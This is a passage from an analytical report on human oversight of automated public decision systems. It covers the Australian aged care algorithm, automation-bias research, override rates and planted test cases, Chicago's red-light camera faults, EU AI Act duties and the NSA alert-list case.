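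The government moved slowly towards some form of human review. In June it left human oversight out of its "rapid review" of how the system sets priorities (The Weekly SOURCE, 2026). On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, co-sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. Labor opposed the bill, and *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (The Greens, 2026) calls its passage a humiliation for the government. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, promised a mechanism of the government's own instead.

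Under that mechanism, assessors refer questionable results to the department. Anderson doubted that this was enough and recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

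The override bill must pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority, to become law. In November a Senate committee was still asking for a change to the law, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The assessors lacked the power to act on what they noticed, so more training or smaller caseloads would not have helped. The remedy is a legal power to override the system's results, but it is hard to decide how wide that power should be. As Aged Care Insite describes the bill, assessors could overturn a result that understates somebody's needs. If they can only raise funding, any results that overstate needs will stand and the total cost can only go up. Letting assessors lower funding too would be better for the budget but harder on the people whose support they cut.

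A reasonable compromise is to let the assessor change the result in either direction, with written reasons, and have a second assessor examine a random sample of the changes. The department would keep most of the consistency it wants and learn which questions in the tool lead to the most overrides, which it can't learn while overrides are forbidden. Sending every doubtful case to head office is even more consistent, but it gives the decision to someone who has never met the applicant and risks the bottleneck that critics predicted for the chief executive of the disability scheme.

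### A hundred and twenty cases a day

In the invented benefits office, a caseworker has full power to reject the software's figure. Suppose her manager gives her 120 cases in an eight-hour day. That leaves four minutes for each case if she takes no breaks and answers no email. In that time she can open the file and see that the two income figures differ, but she doesn't have time to ring an employer and ask whether a payment in July was for work done in June.

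If a careful review takes fifteen minutes, a caseworker can do 32 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing 120 debts would take 30 hours, or a full day's work for nearly four caseworkers. A manager who sets each caseworker's target at 120 a day has in effect decided that most of these debts will get no real review, although the secretary's approval requires a caseworker to decide every debt above $500. A caseworker with that target may confirm almost every debt even if she completely distrusts the software.

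The office could hire three more caseworkers, or it could ask the secretary to raise the $500 limit so that fewer cases need a person. Raising the limit would be worse for the recipients, but the approval would then accurately describe what happens. The office could also ask the secretary for permission to review 32 cases properly and let the other 88 through. If the caseworker picks the 32 at random, the office also gets an estimate of the software's error rate. She will probably catch more errors by picking the cases that look most suspicious, but she will learn little about the rest.

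The best-known figures from real cases come from a private company. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the procedure was meant to speed up payment for routine tests, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

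The design of the screen can have the same effect as a target. The Guardian reported in 2024 that British immigration officials had to give a written explanation when they rejected a Home Office tool's recommendation, but could accept it with one click. Written reasons for overrides are useful to auditors, and the compromise for aged care depends on them. But if overriding takes five minutes longer than accepting, a tired official with a queue will tend to accept. The office can reduce this imbalance by also asking for a short reason in a random share of acceptances, and by counting an override as more work than a confirmation when it measures staff output.

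### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. The evidence that officials show this bias is weaker than most writing on the subject suggests, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers compared.

Some of the strongest recent results come from outside government. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, against 85% for the others, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI. The comparison group saw correct advice, which may have raised its scores, so the errors may not explain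 the whole gap.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test for the European Commission in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This does not necessarily mean that they trusted either system much, because discrimination is a pattern across many cases, and a person who sees one applicant at a time can hardly detect it. Caseworkers are therefore the wrong people for an agency to rely on to notice bias.

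A trial in a real court gave a more reassuring result. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A computer's risk assessment was shown to the judge in a random selection of cases before the bail decision. Seeing it made no significant difference to the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Simply following the computer would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, so deferring to it should have made the judge less accurate, but there was no measurable decline.

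Staff who know a little about AI may defer to it more than those who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, not officials, but the result suggests that a very short training course could make staff rely on a system too much.

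In *"Just Like I Thought"* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested 124 Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. A reviewer who accepts whatever confirms her first impression is not deferring blindly, but she will miss the errors she shares with the software.

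The most cited study is an earlier one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read a prediction about school teachers, along with other information that cast doubt on it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, but they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc thought the recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal might have made officials more alert.

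The Dutch result concerns only whether people trust a machine more than a person. An official who accepts every recommendation from either would show no automation bias by that measure, but would still be useless as a check. The study of doctors in Pakistan instead compared good advice with bad, and the effect was large.

Evidence from an American child protection hotline suggests that experienced staff can catch a machine's mistakes if they have other information to check it against. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a fault that gave some calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the wrong risk score. Call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had talked to the caller and could look up the family's history. The caseworker with four minutes and two income figures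 has no independent information to check the system against.

The main remedy for excess trust is to give reviewers information that the software did not use, and to have them write down their own view before they see its result. Reminding them to be vigilant will probably do less. Writing down a view beforehand takes time, so this measure will fail in any office that has not first reduced its caseloads.

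### Doubts about human review itself

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. In his view, such a policy can be worse than none, because an agency may use the promise of a human reviewer to justify a system it should not have adopted. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their reviewers can do the job before relying on them, and to open that evidence to public scrutiny.

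Canada's directive is an example of what Green criticises. It requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, but a person's presence is not evidence that they catch errors. Later studies do not fully support his pessimism, since the Wisconsin judge and the Dutch officers did not simply follow the computer. His proposal still holds, because it rests on the variation between workplaces. If reviewers catch most errors in one office and few in another, each office has to measure how many its own reviewers catch.

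When better software makes errors rarer, reviewers can find them harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people looking for objects such as tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a benefits file is a different task, but someone who has confirmed 300 correct results in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. An agency that halves its software's error rate should not assume that its caseworkers will still catch the same share of the remaining errors.

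### When staff are right to defer

Deference is sometimes sensible. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the system, and to worsen them when the system was better.

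Human review of a mostly accurate system can add more errors than it removes. Suppose benefits software gets 2% of 10,000 cases wrong, or 200. A caseworker corrects 30% of those errors, or 60, but also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,800 correct results, which adds 98 errors. The office ends up with 238 wrong results instead of 200. If she still corrects 60 errors, her review reduces the total only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 0.6% of the correct results.

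A caseworker should accept the result when the software is better than she is at that kind of question and she has no relevant information that it lacks. If it has compared two dates or added up twelve payslips, she will gain nothing by repeating the work. She should not defer to it on questions outside the calculation, such as whether the recipient really has a single employer. The office also needs somebody else to check that the software is still within its approved limits, because a caseworker who is right to trust a 10% tolerance in March has no way of noticing that a programmer changed it in June.

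The Australian assessors, by contrast, have visited the applicant at home and may have noticed something that none of the questions covers. Even if the algorithm is better than they are on average, which nobody has shown, they may still be better in the unusual cases where they would want to override it.

### What an override rate proves

Managers who want to know whether staff are really checking usually look at the override rate, the share of results that staff replace. A very low one, like the 0.6% in Poland, looks like proof of rubber-stamping. It is also what a very good system with very good reviewers would produce. The two invented offices below each review 10,000 results, and for simplicity every override is correct:

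| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 200 (2%) | 60 (0.6%) |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 30% | 100% |
| Overrides | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong results that reach people | 140 | 0 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | About 15 | 50 |

Managers at both offices see the same override rate, although the first office wrongs 140 people and the second wrongs none. A higher rate would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from bad software, attentive staff or staff who change correct results. A target for overrides would do harm, because staff could meet it by changing results at random.

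A supervisor can tell the two offices apart with planted test cases, shown in the last row. These are files with known errors, slipped in among the real ones to see whether the reviewer finds them. Airport security has used this method for years, with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. A handful of cases is enough, because a reviewer who catches 30% of errors has only about one chance in 400 of catching five out of five. To estimate the catch rate with any precision, the supervisor needs more, perhaps 50 or 100 spread over several months.

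Once the office knows the catch rate, it can estimate the software's error rate. If reviewers catch 30% of planted errors and override 0.6% of real results, the software is wrong in about 2% of cases (0.6% divided by 0.3). This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are more obvious and reviewers catch 60% of them, the estimate would be 1%, half the true figure. The supervisor should therefore copy the errors from cases that people have won on appeal instead of inventing them, and add some found in other ways, since appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contested.

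Planted cases should also be rare. If a fifth of the files were planted, reviewers would expect errors and look harder than usual. Planting fifty wrong results among 10,000 files raises the share of wrong results in the first office from 2% to about 2.5%, which nobody will notice. Some planted files should contain correct results that look odd, so that the supervisor can also learn how often staff change correct results.

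The office must make sure that no planted file leads to a letter or a payment, and it should tell staff in advance that it runs these tests, but not when. It should be slow to punish anyone for a low score. A caseworker who finds 15 of 50 errors with four minutes per case may find 40 with fifteen minutes, and the office can test this by giving her a lighter load for a month. If her score does not improve, she may trust the software too much, or the files may not contain the information she needs to find the errors.

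## Checking that the running system stays within its approval

Planted test cases tell a supervisor how many errors the caseworkers catch, but most of the invented benefits office's 200,000 decisions never reach a caseworker. Somebody has to check the software itself against what the secretary approved. That person should not have written the business rules or the code, and should not report to a manager whose targets depend on the system. The work could go in this order:

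1. Every night, read the live settings and compare them with the register.
2. Every month, draw a random sample of decisions and work out the right answers again from the Act and the approval.
3. Every week, look for sudden changes in appeals, reversals, complaints and the number of demands.
4. Stop the system if any of these signals passes a level that the secretary set beforehand.
5. Twice a year, test that the stop works.

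### Reading the live settings

A small program with read-only access fetches the tolerance, the recovery limit and the version of the business rules from the running system and compares them with the approved values in the register. If the register has a tolerance of 12% and the running software has 10%, the director of debt operations finds out the next morning. The program can't read hard-coded values, so it should also run a few made-up cases through the software. If the approved tolerance is 12%, for instance, a case with a gap of 11% should produce no demand.

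The office should also search its results for every automatic demand above $500 and every demand where the gap was 12% or less. The search should find none, and it can cover all 200,000 decisions at almost no cost.

Chicago's red-light cameras show why a search can be better than an inspection. The city began ticketing drivers by camera in November 2003, and by September 2014 it had issued 5.0 million tickets and taken in more than $520 million. A camera starts recording when a car approaches a changing light above a set trigger speed, which was supposed to be 15 mph for the city's first contractor, Redflex. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Red-Light Camera Program Review* (2014) found that the trigger speed at one approach dropped as low as 5 mph for about seven weeks in 2011, which produced 1,618 extra tickets.

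A technician carried out the monthly maintenance check there on 17 May, in the middle of those seven weeks. The check included the trigger speed, and he noted no problem with it. The camera system had stored the speed of every ticketed car, so a daily search for tickets below 15 mph would have found the fault at once. No surviving record shows who changed the setting, or when and how it was changed back.

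### A tenth of a second in Chicago

Federal guidance recommends that a yellow light last between three and six seconds. While Redflex ran the cameras, it rejected any case with a recorded yellow time below 3.0 seconds, as the city had asked. A new contractor, Xerox, took sole charge on 24 February 2014, and the city told it to accept recorded times down to 2.9 seconds. The transportation department relied on an industry standard that lets a signal deviate from its set time by a tenth of a second.

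The change was to the shortest recorded yellow time at which the city would issue a ticket, which is the kind of parameter an approval should fix. CBS News' *Chicago's traffic lights make drivers see red faster* described it as a change in how long the lights stayed yellow, but the inspector general found no evidence that the city had altered the lights at the intersections he examined.

Hearing officers, who decide drivers' appeals, noticed the short yellow lights because each ticket showed the recorded yellow time. At a hearing in August 2014, where the city sent three lawyers to defend five tickets, Judge Robert Sussman said that 60% to 70% of the tickets were "coming up under three seconds". *City Yellow Lights Too Short, Judge Says Before Tossing Red-Light Tickets* (Brockway, 2014) reports that Sussman dated the problem to Xerox's takeover and said the city claimed to have changed nothing.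 He had been dismissing such tickets routinely.

The dismissals were the best evidence the city had that two of its departments were applying different limits, but its law department evidently attributed them to a misunderstanding by the hearing officers and also proposed to train the officers on yellow times. On 22 September the transportation department told Xerox to suspend tickets below 3.0 seconds. It had made the old cut-off permanent again by 28 October, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General’s Statement to City Council Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety* (2014). The lower limit had applied for up to seven months.

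ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets by shortening yellow-light times, report says* attributes the figure of 77,000 to the inspector general, but his October report gives no count of these tickets. At $100 each, 77,000 tickets would come to $7.7 million.

People disagree about whether this harmed anyone. Streetsblog Chicago's *CDOT Tells Council Improved Red Light Cameras Might Mean More Tickets* (2014) argued that less than a tenth of a second makes no difference to a driver's ability to stop. Xerox also cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, so a recorded 2.9 seconds could have been 2.999 seconds. The inspector general said he had seen no sign that the city meant to be unfair. In February 2018 a state appeals court sided with the city, so the city owed no refunds, according to *Illinois Appellate Court Again Sides With Short Yellow Times*, an article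 on a site that campaigns against traffic cameras.

Those are good arguments about refunds, but they don't excuse the city for making the change without telling the public or, it seems, its own hearing officers. The inspector general suggested that the city either reject all times below three seconds or publish its reasons for accepting them. The City of Chicago's *Automated Red-Light Camera Enforcement Violation Processing Methods & Criteria* (2018) now gives the 3.0-second minimum and explains how the system truncates times, so a driver can check a ticket against the rule.

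### How many decisions to recompute

Searches find only faults that show up in the stored figures. Suppose the benefits software sometimes treats a person with two employers as having one. The stored record looks normal, and only someone who checks the payslips will see that this person was outside the approved scope.

Say that one decision in 200 falls outside the approved limits, or 1,000 a year. The chance that a randomly chosen decision is sound is then 0.995, and the chance that all of *n* decisions are sound is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. The checker wants that chance to be no more than 5%:

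0.995ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6

A random sample of 598 therefore has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad decision. The same formula gives the sample for other error rates:

| Share outside the limits | Decisions a year | Sample needed | Hours, at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 10,000 | 59 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 299 | 75 |
| 1 in 200 | 1,000 | 598 | 150 |
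| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 2,995 | 749 |

The number of decisions the office makes hardly matters. A sample of 598 would do the same job for two million decisions.

If the checker finds no bad decisions in 598 files, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 200, but not that it is zero. She would have a 22% chance of missing a fault that affects 500 people a year. If she does find a bad decision, she should work out the cause and have a programmer search all the other decisions for the same fault.

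Sampling is also slow, which is why the nightly comparison comes first. If she recomputes 50 decisions a month, she has a 22% chance each month of catching the fault that affects one in 200, and the fault has nearly an even chance of going undetected for three months.

She should draw the sample from the list of everyone who receives the benefit, not from the list of demands. Otherwise she will miss people to whom the software wrongly did not send a demand, including those it skipped because a calculation failed.

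### When the checker uses the wrong standard

The formula assumes that the checker recognises every bad decision she checks. If she recognises only 30%, the rate she can detect falls from 0.5% to 0.15%, and she needs 1,996 files instead of 598. If she recognises none, she could recompute all 200,000 decisions and pass every one. The formula then becomes ln(0.05) divided by ln(1), which has no answer because ln(1) is zero.

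Checks miss errors when the checker applies the same mistaken rule as the software. The Australian agencies did this when their quality checks passed the unlawful cancellations. In Chicago, a checker using the city's new instruction to Xerox would have approved every ticket with a recorded yellow of 2.9 seconds, while one using the old 3.0-second rule would have rejected them all after looking at the first few.

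A standard for judging individual decisions can also be the wrong one for checking the system that made them. After the Chicago Tribune reported unexplained spikes in tickets at 12 intersections, the city hired an accounting firm to re-examine photos and videos from those periods. Chicagoist's *Audit Upholds Majority Of Red-Light Camera Tickets* (2014) reports that only 126 of 15,885 tickets were invalid. The reviewers were checking whether each driver had committed a violation. A driver who rolled through a red light at 8 mph had committed one, so his ticket would be upheld even though the camera should never have recorded him. The low figure is reassuring about the drivers' guilt but is almost no evidence of whether the cameras were correctly set.

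Even the 3.0-second rule might be the wrong standard. Many traffic engineers calculate the yellow time for each intersection by allowing one second to react and then adding the approach speed divided by twice a comfortable rate of braking. WBEZ's *Are Chicago's shorter yellow lights unsafe, or just unfair?* (2022) did this for an intersection with a 30 mph limit. It assumed that traffic approaches at 37 mph, or about 54 feet per second, and brakes at 10 feet per second squared:

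1 + 54 / (2 × 10) = 3.7 seconds

The yellow light there lasted exactly 3.0 seconds, which met the city's policy and the federal minimum. A retired federal engineer told WBEZ that such timing was "entrapping drivers", though he thought it was probably safe because the city kept the lights red in all directions for longer than the engineers' formula requires.

The benefits office's checker should therefore record two answers for each file, the result the approval requires and the result the Act requires. If the software's result differs from the approval's, the software no longer does what was approved. If it matches the approval's but not the Act's, the programmers have nothing to fix, and the secretary has to reconsider the approval she signed.

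### What appeals reveal and what they miss

From 2007 to 2013 Chicago issued about 4.1 million camera tickets. Drivers contested 4.6% of them and won 9.6% of those cases, so the city lost on about 0.4% of all tickets. Many other drivers with a good case probably paid the $100 rather than write in or attend a hearing, so the share of tickets that were wrong may be higher than 0.4%. Benefit recipients who are ill, or who don't understand the letter, may be even less likely to appeal.

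The reasons for reversals were more informative than their number. Rhodes, in *The [Thursday] Papers*, quotes the Tribune's analysis of the hearing officers' notes. Between April and October 2014, the officers gave a short yellow light as the reason for more than 200 of about 1,500 successful appeals (13%), compared with 37 of more than 12,000 (0.3%) in the previous four years. A monthly count of the reasons would have shown the change by early summer. But the inspector general found that neither the transportation nor the finance department reviewed the hearing results for signs of trouble, although both met the hearings department every week.

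Totals can hide a local fault. The 1,618 extra tickets from the low trigger speed were about a quarter of 1% of all the tickets Chicago issued in 2011, and they stood out only in the figures for that one camera. The benefits office should break its numbers down by employer, region and version of the business rules.

People don't complain about tickets they didn't get, so a fault that misses violations can go unnoticed. At another Chicago intersection, the detector in the right-turn lane was broken for most of four and a half years, and the inspector general estimated that the city missed up to 45,444 violations. The detector occasionally worked for a few days, which produced the "spikes" in tickets that the Tribune noticed. The lane averaged four tickets a day under Redflex and 32 with Xerox's equipment, so the spikes were closer to the correct level than the usual count was.

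In 2014 the city and Xerox began building an early warning system that raises an alert when a camera's daily count differs significantly from its average over the previous 60 days. This is a sensible way to catch an abrupt change, but with the broken detector it would have flagged the days when the equipment worked. A fault that lasts more than 60 days also becomes part of the average. An alert is a reason to investigate, and the cause may lie outside the software. In 2012, for example, a two-day spike coincided with a damaged traffic signal. On the second day, the camera recorded 33 violations before a crew repaired the signal and one afterwards.

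Someone also has to see checking the system as their job. Under Redflex, the transportation department checked monthly figures for only the ten cameras with the most tickets and the ten with the fewest. Staff told the inspector general that they saw their role as keeping the cameras running, not ensuring their accuracy.

### Setting a level at which the system stops

Under the benefits office's stop rule, appeals can overturn 4,000 decisions a year before the system has to stop. If recipients appealed at the same rate as Chicago's drivers, the office would receive 9,200 appeals a year, and more than 43% would have to succeed to trigger the rule. At Chicago's success rate, appeals would overturn only about 880 decisions, so the limit the secretary chose would probably never stop the system, even though it looks strict.

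A better rule would use several signals and wouldn't wait for the end of the year. The levels below are only illustrations:

| Signal | Investigate | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Live settings and nightly searches | | Any difference from the register |
| Monthly sample of 50 decisions | One outside the limits | Three outside the limits |
| Appeals decided in a month | 15% succeed | 30% succeed, out of at least 100 |
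| Demands sent in a week | 25% above or below the usual number | Twice the usual number |

The stop level for the sample is a compromise that catches frequent errors but rarely catches infrequent ones. If one decision in 20 is bad, a monthly sample of 50 has a 46% chance of containing the three or more bad decisions needed to reach that level, so the office would probably stop within two months. If one in 200 is bad, the chance is only about 0.2% a month. The office would then rely on the "investigate" column, which applies after a single bad decision.

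The effects of stopping a system depend on what it does. If the benefits office holds back its demands for a week, it collects some money late. If an office that pays benefits switches off its software, people may be unable to pay their rent. That office should stop only the decisions that reduce or end a payment and let the rest continue.

Chicago's traffic signals have a stop of this kind. If a yellow light lasts less than 2.7 seconds, a device called a conflict monitor makes the lights flash red in all directions until an electrician resets them. Drivers then treat the junction as a stop sign. The city programs yellow lights to last 3.0 seconds, so the monitor guards against a dangerous failure but would not react to a light that lasted 2.8 seconds. An office needs both a last resort like this one and a stricter check for compliance.

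An untested stop may not work. Australia's employment department learned this when its software went on cancelling payments after the order to pause. To test its own stop, the benefits office could enter a false reading that passes one of the levels, on a day chosen in advance, and measure how long demands keep going out. At about 800 decisions per working day, a three-day delay means 2,400 more decisions. The office should sometimes run the test while the director is on leave, to find out whether the deputy knows what to do. Staff should then check the post room as well as the software, because letters may already be waiting at the printer.

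### The European Union's duties on public users

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. It applies to "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. It calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A public authority must:

- use the system according to the supplier's instructions, and monitor it on that basis
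- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
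- report serious incidents immediately
- refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU database
- tell people that the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them

The Australian aged care tool would have failed the "authority" requirement, because its assessors could see a wrong result but not change it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists what is needed to prove oversight beyond a chart of who reports to whom: a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening, a route for passing on problems and a record of what happened.

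A weakness of the duty to monitor is that the supplier writes the instructions, so an authority can follow them perfectly and still run the system with a threshold that no senior official approved. The duty to suspend doesn't specify a level at which the system must be stopped, so each authority has to set its own. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many purposes. An authority that kept only the minimum and drew its sample once a year would have lost half of that year's logs.

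A public body can also lose evidence it needs when a contractor controls the logs. Redflex had agreed to keep its records for five years after Chicago's last payment, but it stored some maintenance records only on computers at the intersections. Xerox wiped those computers to reuse them, so the inspector general could not rule out that somebody had changed the settings on purpose. A public body should copy the logs to its own storage while the contract is running.

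None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said that technical standards and national regulators were not ready and that compliance was costing more than expected. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU delayed those demands without fixing them.

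A system already in use on the starting date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An authority that launches a benefits system in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. The duties would never apply to the hypothetical benefits office, because its software only carries out rules written by people, and the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover such software.

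### Matching the cost to the stakes

Recomputing 598 files takes one person about a month. If one decision in 200 were a wrong demand for the full $500, the office would be taking $500,000 a year from people who don't owe it. A month's work costs much less than that, but it comes out of the budget of an office that automated to save money.

The same effort would be excessive for a system that only sends appointment reminders, where a sample of 59 a year would be plenty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises Australian agencies to prepare a plan for correcting errors in decisions that could seriously harm people, and to scrutinise those decisions more than ones whose effects are brief and easy to reverse. For a system that can end somebody's only income, even a sample of 2,995 may be too small, because it would still leave up to 200 people a year at risk. A person should check each decision to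 end someone's income before it takes effect, with enough time to do it properly.

Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. The Tribune counted 384 cameras in Chicago. If each gave a false alarm on 1% of days, staff would have about four to investigate every day, and they would soon learn to dismiss them. If the city waited until the same camera gave an alert two days in a row, and false alarms were independent, it would get about 14 false alarms a year. But whenever an alarm was real, wrong tickets would go out for one more day.

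## Renewing, changing and ending an approval

The nightly comparison in the invented benefits office shows whether the software still follows the secretary's approval, but not whether the approval still makes sense. The usual remedy is an expiry date. The office's approval ends on 28 February 2027 unless the secretary renews it, so somebody should review the whole system at least once every three years.

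The value of renewing an approval depends on what the reviewer examines. In the best documented case, an American court renewed its approval of a surveillance programme about every 90 days for more than two and a half years, each time relying on a report that wrongly described a central part of the software.

### The NSA's alert list

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records list which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal watchdog, described the programme's history in a 2014 report, and EFF (2014), a digital rights organisation, filed a copy in court.

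At first the NSA collected the records on the president's authority alone. On 24 May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only the government, took over the approval and ordered telephone companies to hand over their new records every day. The NSA could search them only with a telephone number that met the standard of "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning that specific facts linked the number to a named terrorist group. The order ran for about 90 days, and every application to renew it had to include a report on how the NSA had applied the rules.

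The NSA already had an automated tool called the alert list, which the government had not mentioned in its application. The tool compared incoming telephone records with a list of numbers that interested analysts and alerted them to any match. It searched millions of people's records without a person approving each search, though it made no decisions about anyone.

Within two days of the order, NSA staff rebuilt the list in two parts, one for numbers that met the court's standard and one for numbers that nobody had found to meet it. The software checked both parts against the incoming records, but after a match it traced the number's contacts only if the number was approved.

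For the first renewal, in August 2006, an NSA lawyer drafted the report and emailed it to colleagues on a Saturday, asking them to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true". He had written that the numbers on the alert list met the standard. Nobody corrected this, and the government filed the report on 18 August. Every later report through December 2008 contained a similar description. Each approval lasted 90 days, so this covered about ten renewals.

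Some people at the NSA could have corrected it. In a later declaration, the agency listed staff who knew, or may have known, since May 2006 that the list also contained unapproved numbers. At least two were managers who received the reports.

The mistake came out because people from different offices talked about how the software worked. On 9 January 2009, Department of Justice lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA where staff discussed the alert list, and they emailed the same day to ask whether they had understood correctly. The NSA largely confirmed their understanding on 14 January, and the department told the court the next day. At that point, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) met the standard.

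### What "archived data" meant

The court's order restricted access to "the archived data". According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), NSA staff took this to mean records already stored in the database that analysts search. The NSA checked incoming records against the alert list, so the staff thought the restriction did not yet apply. The department added that the NSA had reviewed all 275 intelligence reports from the programme and found none that came from tracing the contacts of an unapproved number.

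The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) rejected this reading in an order of 2 March. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that it "strains credulity". The NSA chose where to store the records and when to archive them, so its reading would have let it decide when the suspicion standard applied. The government had itself proposed that standard as a central protection for people under no suspicion.

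The NSA had said its lawyers' approval of the alert list was unsurprising because the agency used similar procedures for other intelligence. Walton answered that, if so, the agency had treated these records like any others despite the court's special rules for them, and the cause was not a misunderstood word. The government came close to agreeing by August, when the Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) conceded that in several instances the NSA had handled the records like information from its other collections.

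Engineers do distinguish between data in transit and data in storage, so the government's explanation is not absurd as an account of why staff ran the tool as they did. But it does not explain why the government reported to the court that the numbers on the list met the standard, since there was no reason to do so if staff believed the numbers did not have to meet it. To explain the reports, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the people who reviewed the first one had each understood its terms differently, and that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

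The department argued that nobody had meant to deceive the court, and Walton did not find that anyone had. He faulted officials for failing, whatever the reason, to make sure they understood the tool and described it accurately. For more than two years, that failure had kept the court from stopping daily violations.

### From the March order to the September renewal

Walton let the NSA keep collecting records because the government had repeatedly told the court that the records were vital to national security. But he barred analysts from searching them unless the court approved each phone number, with an exception for imminent threats to life. The NSA could ask for its old powers back only after it finished a review of the whole system, which its director had ordered in January.

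Judge Walton did not accept the NSA's technical repairs as a reason to do less. He wanted a sworn statement that the agency had tested each repair and that it worked, because earlier safeguards had failed. The agency had changed its software in 2008 after 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records, but two analysts still made 280 improper searches in December and January. In a separate matter, the NSA had discovered that a filter meant to block unauthorised data had not worked since the day its site started up.

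In January 2009 the NSA tried to fix the alert list by limiting it to approved numbers, but it loaded the wrong file. About 600 of the American numbers in that file were labelled "approved" even though the agency's lawyers had never done the review that the order required. The NSA switched the tool off on 24 January.

For the full review, technical, legal and operational staff drew a diagram of how the records moved through the NSA's systems, then checked each of 248 sub-components against each of 93 requirements. NSA (2009) reports nine new areas of concern. One was a database of call records that the agency's compliance office had never audited because it did not know the database existed. Later sample checks found no improper searches there. According to the review, the failures happened mainly because the programme's operational, technical, legal and oversight staff lacked a shared understanding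 of it. Oversight had also concentrated on the searches that analysts typed in, and the automated searches were not examined.

On 3 September 2009 Walton again let the NSA decide which numbers met the standard, under more detailed conditions. The government had asked to resume only manual searches. An automated method returned in 2012, this time with the court's express approval, according to *Ancient History*, a post on the blog emptywheel.

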